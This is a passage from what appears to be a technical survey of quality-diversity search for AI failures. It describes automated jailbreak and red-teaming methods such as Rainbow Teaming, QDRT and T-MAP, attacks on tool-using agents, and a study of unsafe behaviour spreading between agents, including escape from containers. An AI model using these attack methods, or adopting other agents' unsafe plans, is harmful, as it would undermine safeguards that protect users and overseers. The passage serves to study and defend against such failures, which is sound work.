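Samvelyan and colleagues then tested each model's archives on other models. On average, prompts succeeded about half as often as on their original target, but the rate varied widely. Prompts found on Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time, whereas prompts found on Mistral worked on GPT-4o 12% of the time and on Llama 2 1% of the time. A likely reason is that Mistral was easy to attack, so even weak prompts could become elites in its archives. This suggests that searching on a robust model produces attacks that work on more models.

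### Whether reusing old prompts helps

An attack on one topic could plausibly be a starting point for an attack on another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this with two simpler versions of the search. One wrote every prompt from scratch, without using the archive. The other mutated archived prompts but kept each mutant in its parent's cell, so a fraud prompt could only lead to more fraud prompts in the same style. Both had lower success rates on Llama 2 than the full method, so reusing prompts and moving between cells both help.

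Rainbow Teaming also compared its search with writing questions from scratch in a question-answering task, where the goal was to find trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model gets wrong and a larger one gets right. The features were the question's topic, question word and length. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording overlaps within a set of texts, so a higher value means more repetition.

| | Reusing old questions | Writing from scratch |
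|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Mean quality | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Writing questions from scratch mostly missed the cells for short questions. Coverage understates the benefit of reuse, because the search also stored questions that did not fool the target if their cell was empty. These got a quality of 0.1, and successful questions got 1. If mean quality was calculated over filled cells, about 90% of the stored questions were successful with reuse and about 77% without it.

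Random search can also find serious failures, but in far fewer cells. In an ablation on three models, *Manifold of Failure* (2026) replaced MAP-Elites with random prompts and kept the same measure of quality. Coverage fell sharply on all three, although on Llama-3-8B the few filled cells still had a high mean quality of 0.85.

### Training a model on its own failures

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the archives to make Llama 2-chat 7B safer. They generated 15 archives, with 1,500 prompts in total, and set three archives aside. A larger Llama 2 model wrote refusals to the 1,200 prompts in the other twelve, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on these refusals.

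On the 300 held-out prompts, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. A new run of Rainbow Teaming on the fine-tuned model reached a success rate of 39% after 2,000 iterations.

The result was 0.3% on the held-out prompts and 39% in the new search because only the new search could adapt to the fine-tuned model. The held-out prompts came from the same mutator and the same 100 cells as the training prompts, and the original search had selected them because they worked on the old model. The fine-tuned model therefore only had to resist attacks similar to those it had just seen. The new search could try thousands of variations on the fine-tuned model and keep the ones that still worked.

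The 0.3% is therefore a fair estimate of the risk from people who copy old attacks, but it greatly underestimates the risk from people who adapt their attacks. Fine-tuning also helped against adaptive attacks, lowering the success rate of the same search from 92% to 39%. A better mutator, a longer search or a style outside the grid might find more successful attacks, so 39% isn't an upper limit. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and fine-tuning to make the model more robust, but they didn't test this.

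### Remembering earlier attacks

Rainbow Teaming discards an elite prompt when a new one replaces it. Toh and colleagues suspected that these discarded prompts could help the mutator, so in Ruby Teaming each cell also keeps a memory of its last three successful mutations. A language model adds a short critique of how well each one produced the desired type of harm. The mutator changes the type of harm as before, then uses the destination cell's memory when it changes the style.

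Toh and colleagues tested Ruby Teaming with 11 types of harm and ten styles, which gave 110 cells. Mistral 7B was the mutator, judge and critic, and Llama 2-chat 7B was the target. After 3,000 iterations, Ruby Teaming had a success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for their own version of Rainbow Teaming.

The improvement was uneven across the 11 types. The success rate rose from 0% to 70% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, and from 30% to 90% for privacy. These two types account for more than half of the total gain. The rate did not change for five types, including one in which neither method ever succeeded.

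Toh and colleagues also report greater diversity, but they measured only how evenly the successes were spread over the types of harm. If nᵢ is the number of successes for type i, N the total number of successes and S the number of types, one of their two measures is

−Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) · ln(nᵢ/N) / ln S

This measure rose from 0.89 to 0.95, which mostly shows that the types with fewer successful attacks caught up with the others. Every type has ten cells, so the measure would reach its maximum of 1 if all 110 attacks succeeded, even if they were nearly identical.

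Remembering more prompts did not always raise the success rate, which after 1,000 iterations was 62% with two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. Toh and colleagues give no error margins for these rates, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also added the remembered prompts and the critiques at the same time, so it is unclear whether the critiques were necessary.

The archive made further attacks easy to generate. Toh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for variations on the 81 successful prompts and got 271, of which 61% worked.

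They could not reproduce Rainbow Teaming's original results, and they mainly blame their mutator, which was a tenth the size of the original. Mutator quality may therefore matter at least as much as memory. The failed reproduction also makes the 54% a weak baseline, and it is unclear whether memory would help a mutator that already does well without it.

### Keeping several prompts in a cell

RainbowPlus, by Dang and colleagues, removes the fixed limit on how many prompts a cell can hold and keeps every prompt permanently once it is added. In each iteration, the mutator writes 20 candidates for one destination cell. A small version of Llama Guard estimates the probability that the response to each candidate is unsafe, and every candidate whose response scores above 0.6 enters the cell.

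This brings back the scoring that Samvelyan and colleagues had rejected. Dang and colleagues' reason is cost. If a candidate has to beat every prompt already in its cell, adding a second prompt takes one comparison, adding a third takes two, and so on. Adding M prompts to each of N cells then takes

N · (1 + 2 + … + M) = N · M(M + 1)/2

comparisons, whereas scoring takes only N · M evaluations. For 100 cells and 20 added prompts each, that is 21,000 comparisons or 2,000 scores. However, the original Rainbow Teaming has one prompt per cell and never faces this problem, so the calculation doesn't show that RainbowPlus is faster than Rainbow Teaming.

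In practice, it was faster on two targets and slower on the other two. Dang and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 iterations from each of six sets of harmful prompts. To compare success rates more fairly, the table uses only the highest-scoring prompt in each RainbowPlus cell. The ranges cover the six starting sets.

| Target | Success, Rainbow Teaming | Success, RainbowPlus | Hours, Rainbow Teaming | Hours, RainbowPlus | Prompts stored by RainbowPlus |
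|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36–47% | 82–90% | 14.8 | 10.8 | 8,100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3–14% | 66–91% | 1.2 | 8.4 | 7,165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29–32% | 90–94% | 8.8 | 4.8 | 6,370 |
| Ministral-8B | 54–64% | 96–97% | 2.5 | 6.6 | 10,418 |

RainbowPlus clearly produces many more working prompts, but it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from its larger cells. It also generates 20 candidates per iteration, while Rainbow Teaming, as Dang and colleagues describe it, generates one. They consider the larger cells and the scoring inseparable and did not test the larger cells alone. The baseline is again weak, with a mutator of only three billion parameters.

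The scores may also overstate RainbowPlus's performance, because one version of Llama Guard chose the prompts and a larger version measured the success rate. In Samvelyan and colleagues' test, selecting prompts by Llama Guard's score raised the success rate measured by Llama Guard but lowered the rate measured by GPT-4.

In a shorter experiment on Llama 2, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 66% to 94% but cut the number of stored prompts from 210 to 102. If the rate applies to all stored prompts, the archive held about 96 successful attacks at the higher threshold, compared with about 139 at the lower one.

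Dang and colleagues found that RainbowPlus was about as diverse in wording as Rainbow Teaming, with both scoring around 0.84 on most targets, where 1 would mean no overlap. But they compared only one prompt per cell, so the score doesn't measure how much the thousands of other prompts repeat one another. Larger cells also change the search. RainbowPlus still chooses destination cells evenly, but it picks parents uniformly from all stored prompts, so a cell with 200 prompts supplies 200 times as many parents as a cell with one. In MAP-Elites, both cells would have the same chance of supplying a parent.

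On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of nine other methods. Its success rate was much lower on the two closed models, at 29% on GPT-4o Mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano, where AutoDAN-Turbo reached 20.5%.

### Training attackers for particular cells

All these methods use the mutator as it is and improve the prompts. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, or QDRT for short, train the attacker itself. Tava's attacker earned the same reward for every successful attack, so it could settle on a few tricks. A QDRT attacker receives an instruction that names a cell, and its reward depends on succeeding in that cell. For type of harm c, style s and prompt x, the reward is

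r(c, s, x) = E[ p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y) ]

where y is the target's response and E denotes the average over possible responses. The last factor, r(x, y), is the probability that the response is unsafe. The other two are the probabilities that the harm is of type c and that the prompt has style s. Llama Guard 3 estimates the harm, and a general-purpose language model estimates the style.

Suppose the response is unsafe with probability 0.9 and the harm is of the requested type with probability 0.8. If the style also fits with probability 0.9, the reward is 0.65. If the style fits with probability only 0.1, the reward drops to 0.07, even though the attack is just as harmful. Repeating one trick in every cell therefore no longer gets a high reward each time.

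QDRT uses both prescribed and measured descriptors. Its archive is a grid of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 types of harm and 11 styles. Each instruction to an attacker model prescribes a cell, but QDRT files the finished prompt under the type and style that classifiers measure. Each cell holds several high-scoring prompts, which the attackers reuse as training examples. Four attackers, all based on the small 2019 model GPT-2, divide the styles. Every 400 training steps, QDRT checks which styles each attacker produces most and reassigns the styles accordingly.

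Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with Rainbow Teaming, Ruby Teaming and two other ways of training an attacker, REINFORCE and GFlowNets. REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning that rewards only success. GFlowNets train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, which should preserve more variety. Each entry gives coverage and then the QD-score, which has a maximum of 154.

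| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Ruby Teaming | 58%, 45.5 | 82%, 74.8 | 54%, 64.6 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

QDRT's advantage on Llama and Gemma comes from filling more cells. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives a mean quality on Llama of about 0.69 for QDRT, 0.70 for GFlowNets and 0.72 for REINFORCE. QDRT's mean is also lower than those of the other two methods on Gemma. Qwen is the only model on which its attacks are also better on average. The lower means are partly to be expected, since a method that fills nearly every cell has to include the difficult ones.

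Rainbow Teaming's coverage is surprisingly low, given that its mutator writes prompts for specific cells across the whole grid. When their descriptors were measured, the prompts fell in only 40% to 66% of the cells, which suggests that many did not fit the cell they were competing for. But the comparison with the trained attackers is slightly unfair to Rainbow and Ruby Teaming, because they started from ordinary benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers started from prompts that PAIR had already improved.

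Before any reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate example attacks, with or without naming each example's cell in the instruction. Naming the cell raised coverage from 60% to 75% on Llama, from 69% to 83% on Gemma and from 73% to 82% on Qwen. REINFORCE training, which started from the version without cell names, raised its QD-score but reduced its coverage on all three targets, the same narrowing that Tava observed.

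Using several attackers seems to matter less. On Gemma, two attackers filled 96% of the cells and four or eight filled 98%, although the QD-score rose from 91.3 with two attackers to 99.6 with eight.

GPT-4.1 judged style both during training and in the final evaluation, so the attackers could have learned to satisfy that judge. Wang and colleagues therefore had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, label the styles again. QDRT's QD-score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama, from 93.9 to 91.9 on Gemma and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen, but QDRT still scored well above the other two trained attackers. This check covered only style, and Llama Guard 3 still supplied both the training reward and the final measure of harm.

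## From single prompts to agents and multi-agent simulations

A prompt in Rainbow Teaming succeeds or fails in a single exchange, but many AI systems act over many steps. An agent that manages email might search the inbox, open a message, write a reply and send it, and the harm may happen only if every step works. A scenario for such an agent sets up the starting situation, so both its quality and its kind can depend on what happens afterwards.

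This makes the MAP-Elites loop harder to run. Each trial takes longer because the tester has to play out the whole situation. Trials are also noisier, since one unlucky step can change the rest of the trial, so a scenario can become an elite by chance. Scenarios also have to be runnable. A chatbot can still be tested with a clumsily worded prompt, but a robot simulation can't start with two bottles in the same place, and an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have. Roboticists dealt with these problems before anyone used a language model as a mutator.

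### A robot arm that guesses what its user wants

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched for failures of a robot arm that helps a person grasp a bottle. The person steers the arm with a joystick, while the robot guesses which bottle the person wants and moves towards it. Each scenario sets the positions of the bottles and five sideways errors in the path of a simulated user. A scenario's quality is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds.

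The worst scenario here might be a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find and unlikely to happen. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how inaccurate the user can be, and how close together the bottles can stand, before the robot fails. They made these the two features of an archive with 2,500 cells. In another archive, they replaced the size of the user's errors with an estimate of how rationally the user steers.

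They compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that looks for the single best solution. Each entry gives coverage, then QD-score, after 10,000 simulated scenarios, averaged over five runs.

| Archive | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | 22.3%, 3,464 | 24.8%, 4,540 | 62.8%, 10,128 |
| Distance and errors, 2 bottles | 48.4%, 7,782 | 38.9%, 7,422 | 63.0%, 11,216 |
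| Distance and errors, 3 bottles | 41.9%, 7,586 | 34.5%, 7,265 | 57.4%, 11,204 |

Random search does badly because random scenarios are mostly alike in the features that matter. The total error is √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where random search draws each d between −0.05 and 0.05. The total ranges from 0 to 0.11 but is usually close to 0.065. It falls below 0.01 only when all five errors are tiny, which happens about once in 19,000 random scenarios. MAP-Elites can reach such a low total in small steps, by mutating elites whose errors are already fairly small.

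The most surprising failure in this part of the archive occurred when one bottle stood close behind the other. Even with a nearly perfect user, the robot stopped at the front bottle and never reached the back one. The robot's cost function gives a discount near a bottle, so the robot overestimated the probability that the front bottle was the goal. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the discount, the robot reached the back bottle. They also reproduced some of the generated scenarios on a real arm. A real user could free the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it goes, but would have to work against the robot.

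Neither feature measures whether the bottles stand in line. The search found this arrangement because it produced the slowest trials in some cells for accurate users. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest that testers turn such discoveries into new features and search again.

Their 10,000 trials took about 20 minutes on 100 parallel threads. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, studied a task in which a person and a robot work side by side on several objects, and a single simulation takes a couple of minutes. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome, ran a quality-diversity search on the predictions, and simulated only the scenarios the search found. At first the search exploits errors in the predictions, but the simulations reveal these errors, and the network is then trained on the results.

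Many of the generated scenarios could not run because objects overlapped or lay outside the work area. Bhatt and colleagues repaired them with a program that finds the smallest set of moves that makes a scenario valid. The repair moved stray objects to the edge of the work area, so nothing steered the search toward placing objects inside it. To correct this, Bhatt and colleagues also lowered each scenario's quality according to how much repair it needed.

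With the same number of simulations, the version with predictions had a significantly higher QD-score than MAP-Elites in two of three tests and about the same score in the third. In the slow task it also saved time overall, despite the extra work of training the network.

### Regret in simulated football

In long situations, it is also hard to tell a mistake from bad luck. Adaptive stress testing often found crashes that no driver could have avoided, and a football team can start from a position in which any team would concede. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (MADRID; Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured quality by regret, the gap between how well the target does and how well the best possible team would have done from the same position.

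The target was TiZero, a team of ten AI-controlled players that had trained for 45 days and was then the strongest system for the full 11-a-side version of a football video game. A scenario is the starting position of the ball and 20 players, and play continues for up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. Let Vₓ(A, B) be the average result for team A against team B from position x, where a goal for A counts 1, a goal for B counts −1 and no goal counts 0. Play stops after the first goal. If T is TiZero and π* is the best possible team, then

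Regret(x) = Vₓ(π*, T) − Vₓ(T, T)

Nobody has the best possible team, π*, so MADRID replaces it with a reference team R. There are 51 reference teams: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. The best possible team does at least as well as R, so apart from noise the estimated regret can't exceed the true regret. The outcome of a shot is partly random, and each estimate is an average over four repetitions.

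Suppose the reference team scores in three of four repetitions and the fourth ends without a goal, so its average is 0.75. If TiZero concedes in two repetitions from the same position and the other two end without a goal, its average is −0.5 and the estimated regret is 1.25. If any team would concede every time from that position, both averages are −1 and the regret is 0.

The archive has 160 zones for the ball and a third axis for the reference team, which makes 8,160 cells. Mutation moves the players and the ball by random amounts and doesn't use a language model.

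Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first sampled random positions without an archive, and its average regret was slightly negative because TiZero is better than the reference teams in most situations. The second stored its best positions in an archive but generated every new one from scratch. It kept up with MADRID at first and then fell behind. This matches Rainbow Teaming's comparisons and is more evidence that old scenarios are useful starting points.

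In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who walked slowly with the ball could get past three defenders. TiZero also shot from narrow angles and failed to pass to better-placed teammates.

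Samvelyan and colleagues identified these mistakes by watching the positions with the highest regret. The archive didn't sort them, because a cell records only where the ball is and which team did better. The search could place the players anywhere, so some of these positions may never come up in a normal match.

### T-MAP and agents with tools

*T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to agents that use tools, with a language model as the mutator. The scenario is still a prompt, but success depends on what the agent does in response. The archive combines eight types of harm with eight styles of attack, so it holds up to 64 prompts. T-MAP's main change to Rainbow Teaming is to give the mutator information from the agent's trajectory, which is the record of its reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

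After writing one prompt for each cell, the search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the cells with the most successful elites, and pick a destination cell at random, every cell having the same chance.
2. Have an analyst model read the trajectories of both cells' elites and explain why the parent succeeded and why the destination's elite failed.
3. Have the mutator write a new prompt for the destination cell, using these explanations and a graph of earlier tool calls.
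4. Run the agent on the new prompt and have the judge rate the trajectory.
5. Replace the destination's elite if the new prompt reaches a higher level of success. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two trajectories.
6. Add the new tool calls to the graph.

The graph has an arrow for each pair of tools that an agent has used one after the other. Each arrow stores how often that step succeeded and failed, and why. The mutator can therefore avoid plans that depend on steps that usually fail, even if the failures occurred in other cells.

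The judge uses four levels. At level 0, the agent refuses and calls no tools; at level 1, its tool calls produce errors; at level 2, it carries out part of the harmful task; and at level 3, it completes the task. A judge that read only the agent's reply could score a failed attempt as a success.

The main experiment used GPT-5-mini as the target in five environments: code execution, Slack (a workplace chat service), Gmail, a web browser and a file system. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the mutator, analyst and judge. Each search tried 300 prompts per environment. The table shows the share of elites that reached level 3. "One prompt per cell" involves no search. "Refinement" improves each cell's prompt using only that cell's trajectory, and "Rainbow-style" rewrites successful prompts for other cells without analysing trajectories.

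| Environment | One prompt per cell | Refinement | Rainbow-style | T-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 0.0% | 3.1% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 0.0% | 10.9% | 28.1% | 64.1% |
| Gmail | 0.0% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 46.9% |
| Web browser | 1.6% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| File system | 7.8% | 40.6% | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Average | 1.9% | 15.6% | 32.5% | 57.8% |

T-MAP outperformed the Rainbow-style search by 34 to 36 percentage points on Slack, Gmail and the browser, but by only 8 to 13 on code and files. On Gmail and the browser, even refinement within a single cell did better than the Rainbow-style search. So in these two environments, knowing what went wrong during the task seems to have mattered more than borrowing a successful prompt from another cell.

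The Rainbow-style search was fairly good at getting the agent to start. On average, the agent refused only 23.1% of the search's elites, compared with 12.5% for T-MAP. But for another 44.4%, the agent didn't refuse but also didn't complete the harm, compared with 29.7% for T-MAP.

Both of T-MAP's additions help. Without the graph, level 3 successes fell from 58.4% to 45.7% and the share of prompts that ended in errors rose from 11.0% to 20.1%. Without the analyst, successes fell to 49.8% and refusals rose from 11.9% to 15.6%. But the additions require extra model calls, and the comparison matches only the number of attack prompts. A Rainbow-style search with the same total number of model calls could have tried more prompts.

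### Different actions, words and meanings

An archive can be full of prompts that all make the agent do the same thing. *T-MAP* therefore measures diversity in three ways. The first is the number of different sequences of tool calls that reached level 3. The second is self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and the third is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of elites, computed with an embedding model. For the last two, lower values mean more diversity.

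| Method | Successful action sequences | Overlap in words | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 6.0 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Refinement | 9.2 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Rainbow-style | 12.8 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| T-MAP | 21.8 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

T-MAP does best on all three, but the first column partly reflects success rate, because a search with few successes can't find many different successful sequences. T-MAP's elites succeeded 1.8 times as often as the Rainbow-style ones, and it produced 1.7 times as many different sequences, so both methods produced about 0.6 different sequences per successful elite. This comparison is rough because *T-MAP* counts sequences from all the prompts it evaluated but gives success rates only for the elites. Still, it suggests that T-MAP found more ways to cause harm mainly because it succeeded more often.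 The count also treats two sequences as different when the only difference is that the agent repeated a call.

The Rainbow-style search produces prompts with much more repetitive wording than the methods that don't borrow from other cells. *T-MAP* also describes these prompts as more alike in meaning, but the figures don't support this, as all four alternatives score 0.52. In Rainbow Teaming's trivia experiment, by contrast, reusing old questions made the wording less repetitive. The effect of reuse on repetition may depend on how much of the parent the mutator keeps.

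The judge's ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.83 on 96 trajectories). All 96 came from T-MAP, so the test doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate for the other methods. The experiments also ran in sandboxes without the permission checks and user confirmations that a real product may have, so 57.8% is not an estimate of how often such attacks would work in practice.

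In another experiment, the agent had tools from two or three environments at once. Of the distinct action sequences that T-MAP found, 46% crossed from one environment to another, compared with 14–23% for the other methods. The archive does not require this kind of variety, since its cells are not defined by tools.

*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) illustrates a problem with grids that ignore the agent's actions. A language model wrote 90 test tasks for an airline's customer-service agent, arranged in a grid by the requirement each one tests and by whether it is a normal, unusual or difficult case. Yadav then deliberately damaged the agent in several ways, including by telling it to pass every customer to a human. On a separate set of handwritten tasks, this change raised the share of conversations with a transfer from 36% to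 84%, but the grid had no feature for transfers.

Yadav proposes features taken from the trajectory, such as which tools the agent called and whether it ended by refusing or by transferring the customer. Yadav hasn't tested this, and noise would be an obstacle. In reruns, the undamaged agent passed only one of three tasks it had passed the first time.

### Searching for failures of a whole population

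MADRID has an archive and two teams of interacting agents, but its mutator adds random noise. T-MAP has an archive and a language-model mutator, but it targets one agent. No published search for failures seems to combine a language-model mutator, an archive and a population of interacting agents.

The closest system has all three parts but looks for success. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, simulated six language-model agents that gather resources on a small grid. Every ten turns, the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least. A language model rewrites the agents' shared rules, and the search keeps rules that make the society more stable. The stability score is

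S = max(0, 0.5·P + 0.3·V − 0.2·C)

where P is the progress of the agents' building projects, V the share of agents that survive and C the amount of conflict. The best rules had an average score of 0.556, close to the maximum of 0.6, while rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. Agents with the helpful rules spent 62% of their actions on social behaviour, mainly messages, compared with 0.9% for agents with the evolved rules.

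Turning this into a search for failures would require changing the score formula and the archive's features, as well as reversing the score. The formula sets every negative value to zero, so all complete collapses tie and the search could not rank them by severity. The archive's 8 × 8 grid sorts rules by their complexity and by the stability score itself, so one of its two axes repeats the quality measure and doesn't describe the kind of society.

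The number of model calls required may be one reason nobody has built such a search. If forty agents take 20 steps each, running 300 scenarios four times each requires 960,000 calls, not counting those made by the mutator and judge. Repeated runs matter for populations too, since scores for the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 over ten runs with the same rules.

Some tests for groups of agents don't use a language model to write scenarios. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) mentions one, MASTest, which measures the diversity of both individual agents' behaviour and the whole team's. A population archive would need something like this team-level measure, because a failure can come from how agents affect one another.

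### Descriptors for failures that spread

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to break such failures into measurable parts. It starts from a real incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An investigation it cites counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

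Wu and colleagues compare this kind of failure to an epidemic. One agent starts to behave unsafely without prompting from another, which they call mutation (a different meaning from the mutation of scenarios). Other agents read its plan and adopt it, which is contagion. Some of them later return to safe behaviour or an operator stops them, which is recovery.

Rare mutations can still be likely somewhere in a large population. If an agent goes wrong in one of 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one case in 10,000 independent decisions is 63%. What happens next depends on the average number of further agents that each affected agent infects:

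R₀ = (λ / γ) · q

Here λ is the rate at which an affected agent passes its plan to others, 1/γ is the average time until it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the plan. Suppose an agent passes the plan on twice an hour for three hours. If recipients adopt it 40% of the time, R₀ is 2.4 and the failure can spread through the population. At 10%, R₀ is 0.6 and an outbreak reaches 2.5 agents on average, including the first.

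To measure susceptibility, Wu and colleagues gave models 20 tasks in three versions: an ordinary task, a direct request for something harmful, and another agent's unsafe work in progress, which a modified model had produced in advance. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action, with one run per task.

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Unsafe work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
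| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that almost never starts a harmful action can therefore be quite likely to continue one. The difference between the last two columns is small for Qwen, which already complied with most direct requests, but is 30 to 45 percentage points for the others.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether supposedly separate agents can reach one another. In one popular test setup, agents run in isolated environments called containers. The researchers were able to pass information between two containers because both were on the same default network, but they supplied the address themselves and no agents took part. They tested communication and susceptibility separately and did not observe an outbreak.

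They did not propose an archive, but each part of their account suggests a feature that a search could measure:

| Part of the failure | Possible feature | Evidence from Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start | number of agents that go wrong on their own | harm in 0–5% of ordinary tasks |
| Path | message, shared file or shared network | working connection between two containers |
| Adoption | share of exposed agents that act on the plan | harm in 40–95% of tasks after exposure |
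| Spread | number of agents in the longest chain | not measured |
| Recovery | time to recovery, and whether the agent corrected itself | not measured |

These features could separate failures that produce the same outcome in different ways. In the earlier example of forty purchasing agents, suppose a false message reaches one agent and twelve agents eventually place bad orders. In one scenario, the first agent posts the message on a shared board, where the other eleven read it. In another, the message passes from agent to agent in a chain of twelve. Both scenarios belong in the cell (false message, 1), so if the same share of orders fails, the archive keeps only one. Closing the board would stop the first failure but not the second. If chain length were a feature, the archive would keep both.

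Measuring the chain requires a log of which agent read which message and what it did next. Without one, a tester can't tell whether twelve agents infected one another or each made the same mistake after reading the same faulty instructions. Recovery also has to be measured carefully, because an agent that does no harm hasn't necessarily recovered. When DeepSeek V4 Flash received only part of the unsafe work, it did no harm in any of 60 trials but never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 trials and left the other 38 unresolved.

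The features will also vary between runs. The same false message might reach two agents in one run and twelve in the next, which would put one scenario in two cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe a standard remedy for noisy simulations, which is to run each scenario several times and average the features as well as the quality. For outbreaks, though, an average could be misleading. A message that is equally likely to reach two agents or twelve would go into the cell for seven, which never happens in any run.

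## What a behavioural descriptor measures

A behavioural descriptor is defined as the output of a function d that assigns each scenario to exactly one cell in the grid. But some searches place scenarios in cells without computing such a function, and many "behavioural" descriptors are unrelated to what the target does. This section uses four distinctions to separate these cases.

### Four distinctions

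A descriptor can be measured or prescribed, but only a measured one fits the definition, because a prescribed one isn't a function of the scenario. Samvelyan and colleagues define d formally for Rainbow Teaming, but their algorithm never computes it and instead files each prompt under the cell it was written for. If the mutator wrote the same prompt for two cells, that prompt would have two descriptors.

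A descriptor can describe either the input or the target's behaviour, and Mouret and Clune allow both. A tester can read a robot's height and weight off its body, but has to run the robot to measure its energy use per metre. For a prompt x, the equivalent of running the robot is collecting the target's response y, which gives a descriptor d(x, y). Responses to the same prompt vary, so one prompt can have many descriptors. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, treat the descriptor as a probability distribution and file each solution under its average. That works for numerical descriptors such as distance, but categories such as fraud and self-harm can't be averaged, so a tester would have to use the most frequent one.

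The third distinction is between categories, such as type of harm, and continuous scales, which the tester must divide into intervals. *Manifold of Failure* shifts prompts along two continuous scales and divides each into 25 intervals, giving 625 cells. A small error on a scale moves a scenario to a neighbouring cell at most, but a wrong category places it among scenarios of a different kind.

People can choose a descriptor's features, or an algorithm can learn them. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, a language model sorts the texts, but people chose the scale, so the descriptor isn't learned. *SpecEvo* (2026), a search for scientific programs, learns its features and refits them after every 50 evaluations.

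The table covers most of the searches described so far. People chose the features in all of them.

| Search | Features | How the search gets the label | What the label describes | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search in the maze | final position | measured | behaviour | continuous |
| Evolution through Large Models | height, width, mass | measured | the robot's body | continuous |
| AI feedback, poems | genre, tone | measured | the poem | categories |
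| Robot arm | distance between bottles, user's errors | measured | starting conditions | continuous |
| MADRID | zone of the ball | measured | starting conditions | continuous |
| Rainbow Teaming, Ruby Teaming, RainbowPlus, T-MAP | type of harm, style of attack | prescribed | the prompt | categories |
| QDRT | type of harm | prescribed, then measured | the prompt and the response | categories |
| QDRT | style of attack | prescribed, then measured | the prompt | categories |

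Among the searches for attacks on language models, only QDRT has a feature that depends on the target's response. The others sort prompts by what the attacker asks for and how. They can therefore assign a prompt to a cell before running the target, but their grids can't separate two different failures that start from the same kind of prompt. QDRT's feature, the type of harm, isn't always informative either, because Wang and colleagues use whichever type their classifier scores as most probable, even when the response is a refusal.

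### When a scenario is in the wrong cell

If a mutator writes a scenario that doesn't fit its target cell, this does no harm as long as the descriptor is measured correctly, because the scenario then competes in the cell where it belongs. If the descriptor is prescribed, or the sorter makes a mistake, the scenario competes in the wrong cell.

The marketplace example shows the damage a sorting error can do. Suppose the archive holds the false message about stock, with quality 0.10, and the real service outage, with quality 0.25. The next scenario is the false report that the supplier is offline, with quality 0.30. It is a false message, but a careless sorter could easily file it as an outage.

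| | Cell (false message, 1) | Cell (service outage, 1) | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | stock message, 0.10 | real outage, 0.25 | 2/9 | 0.35 |
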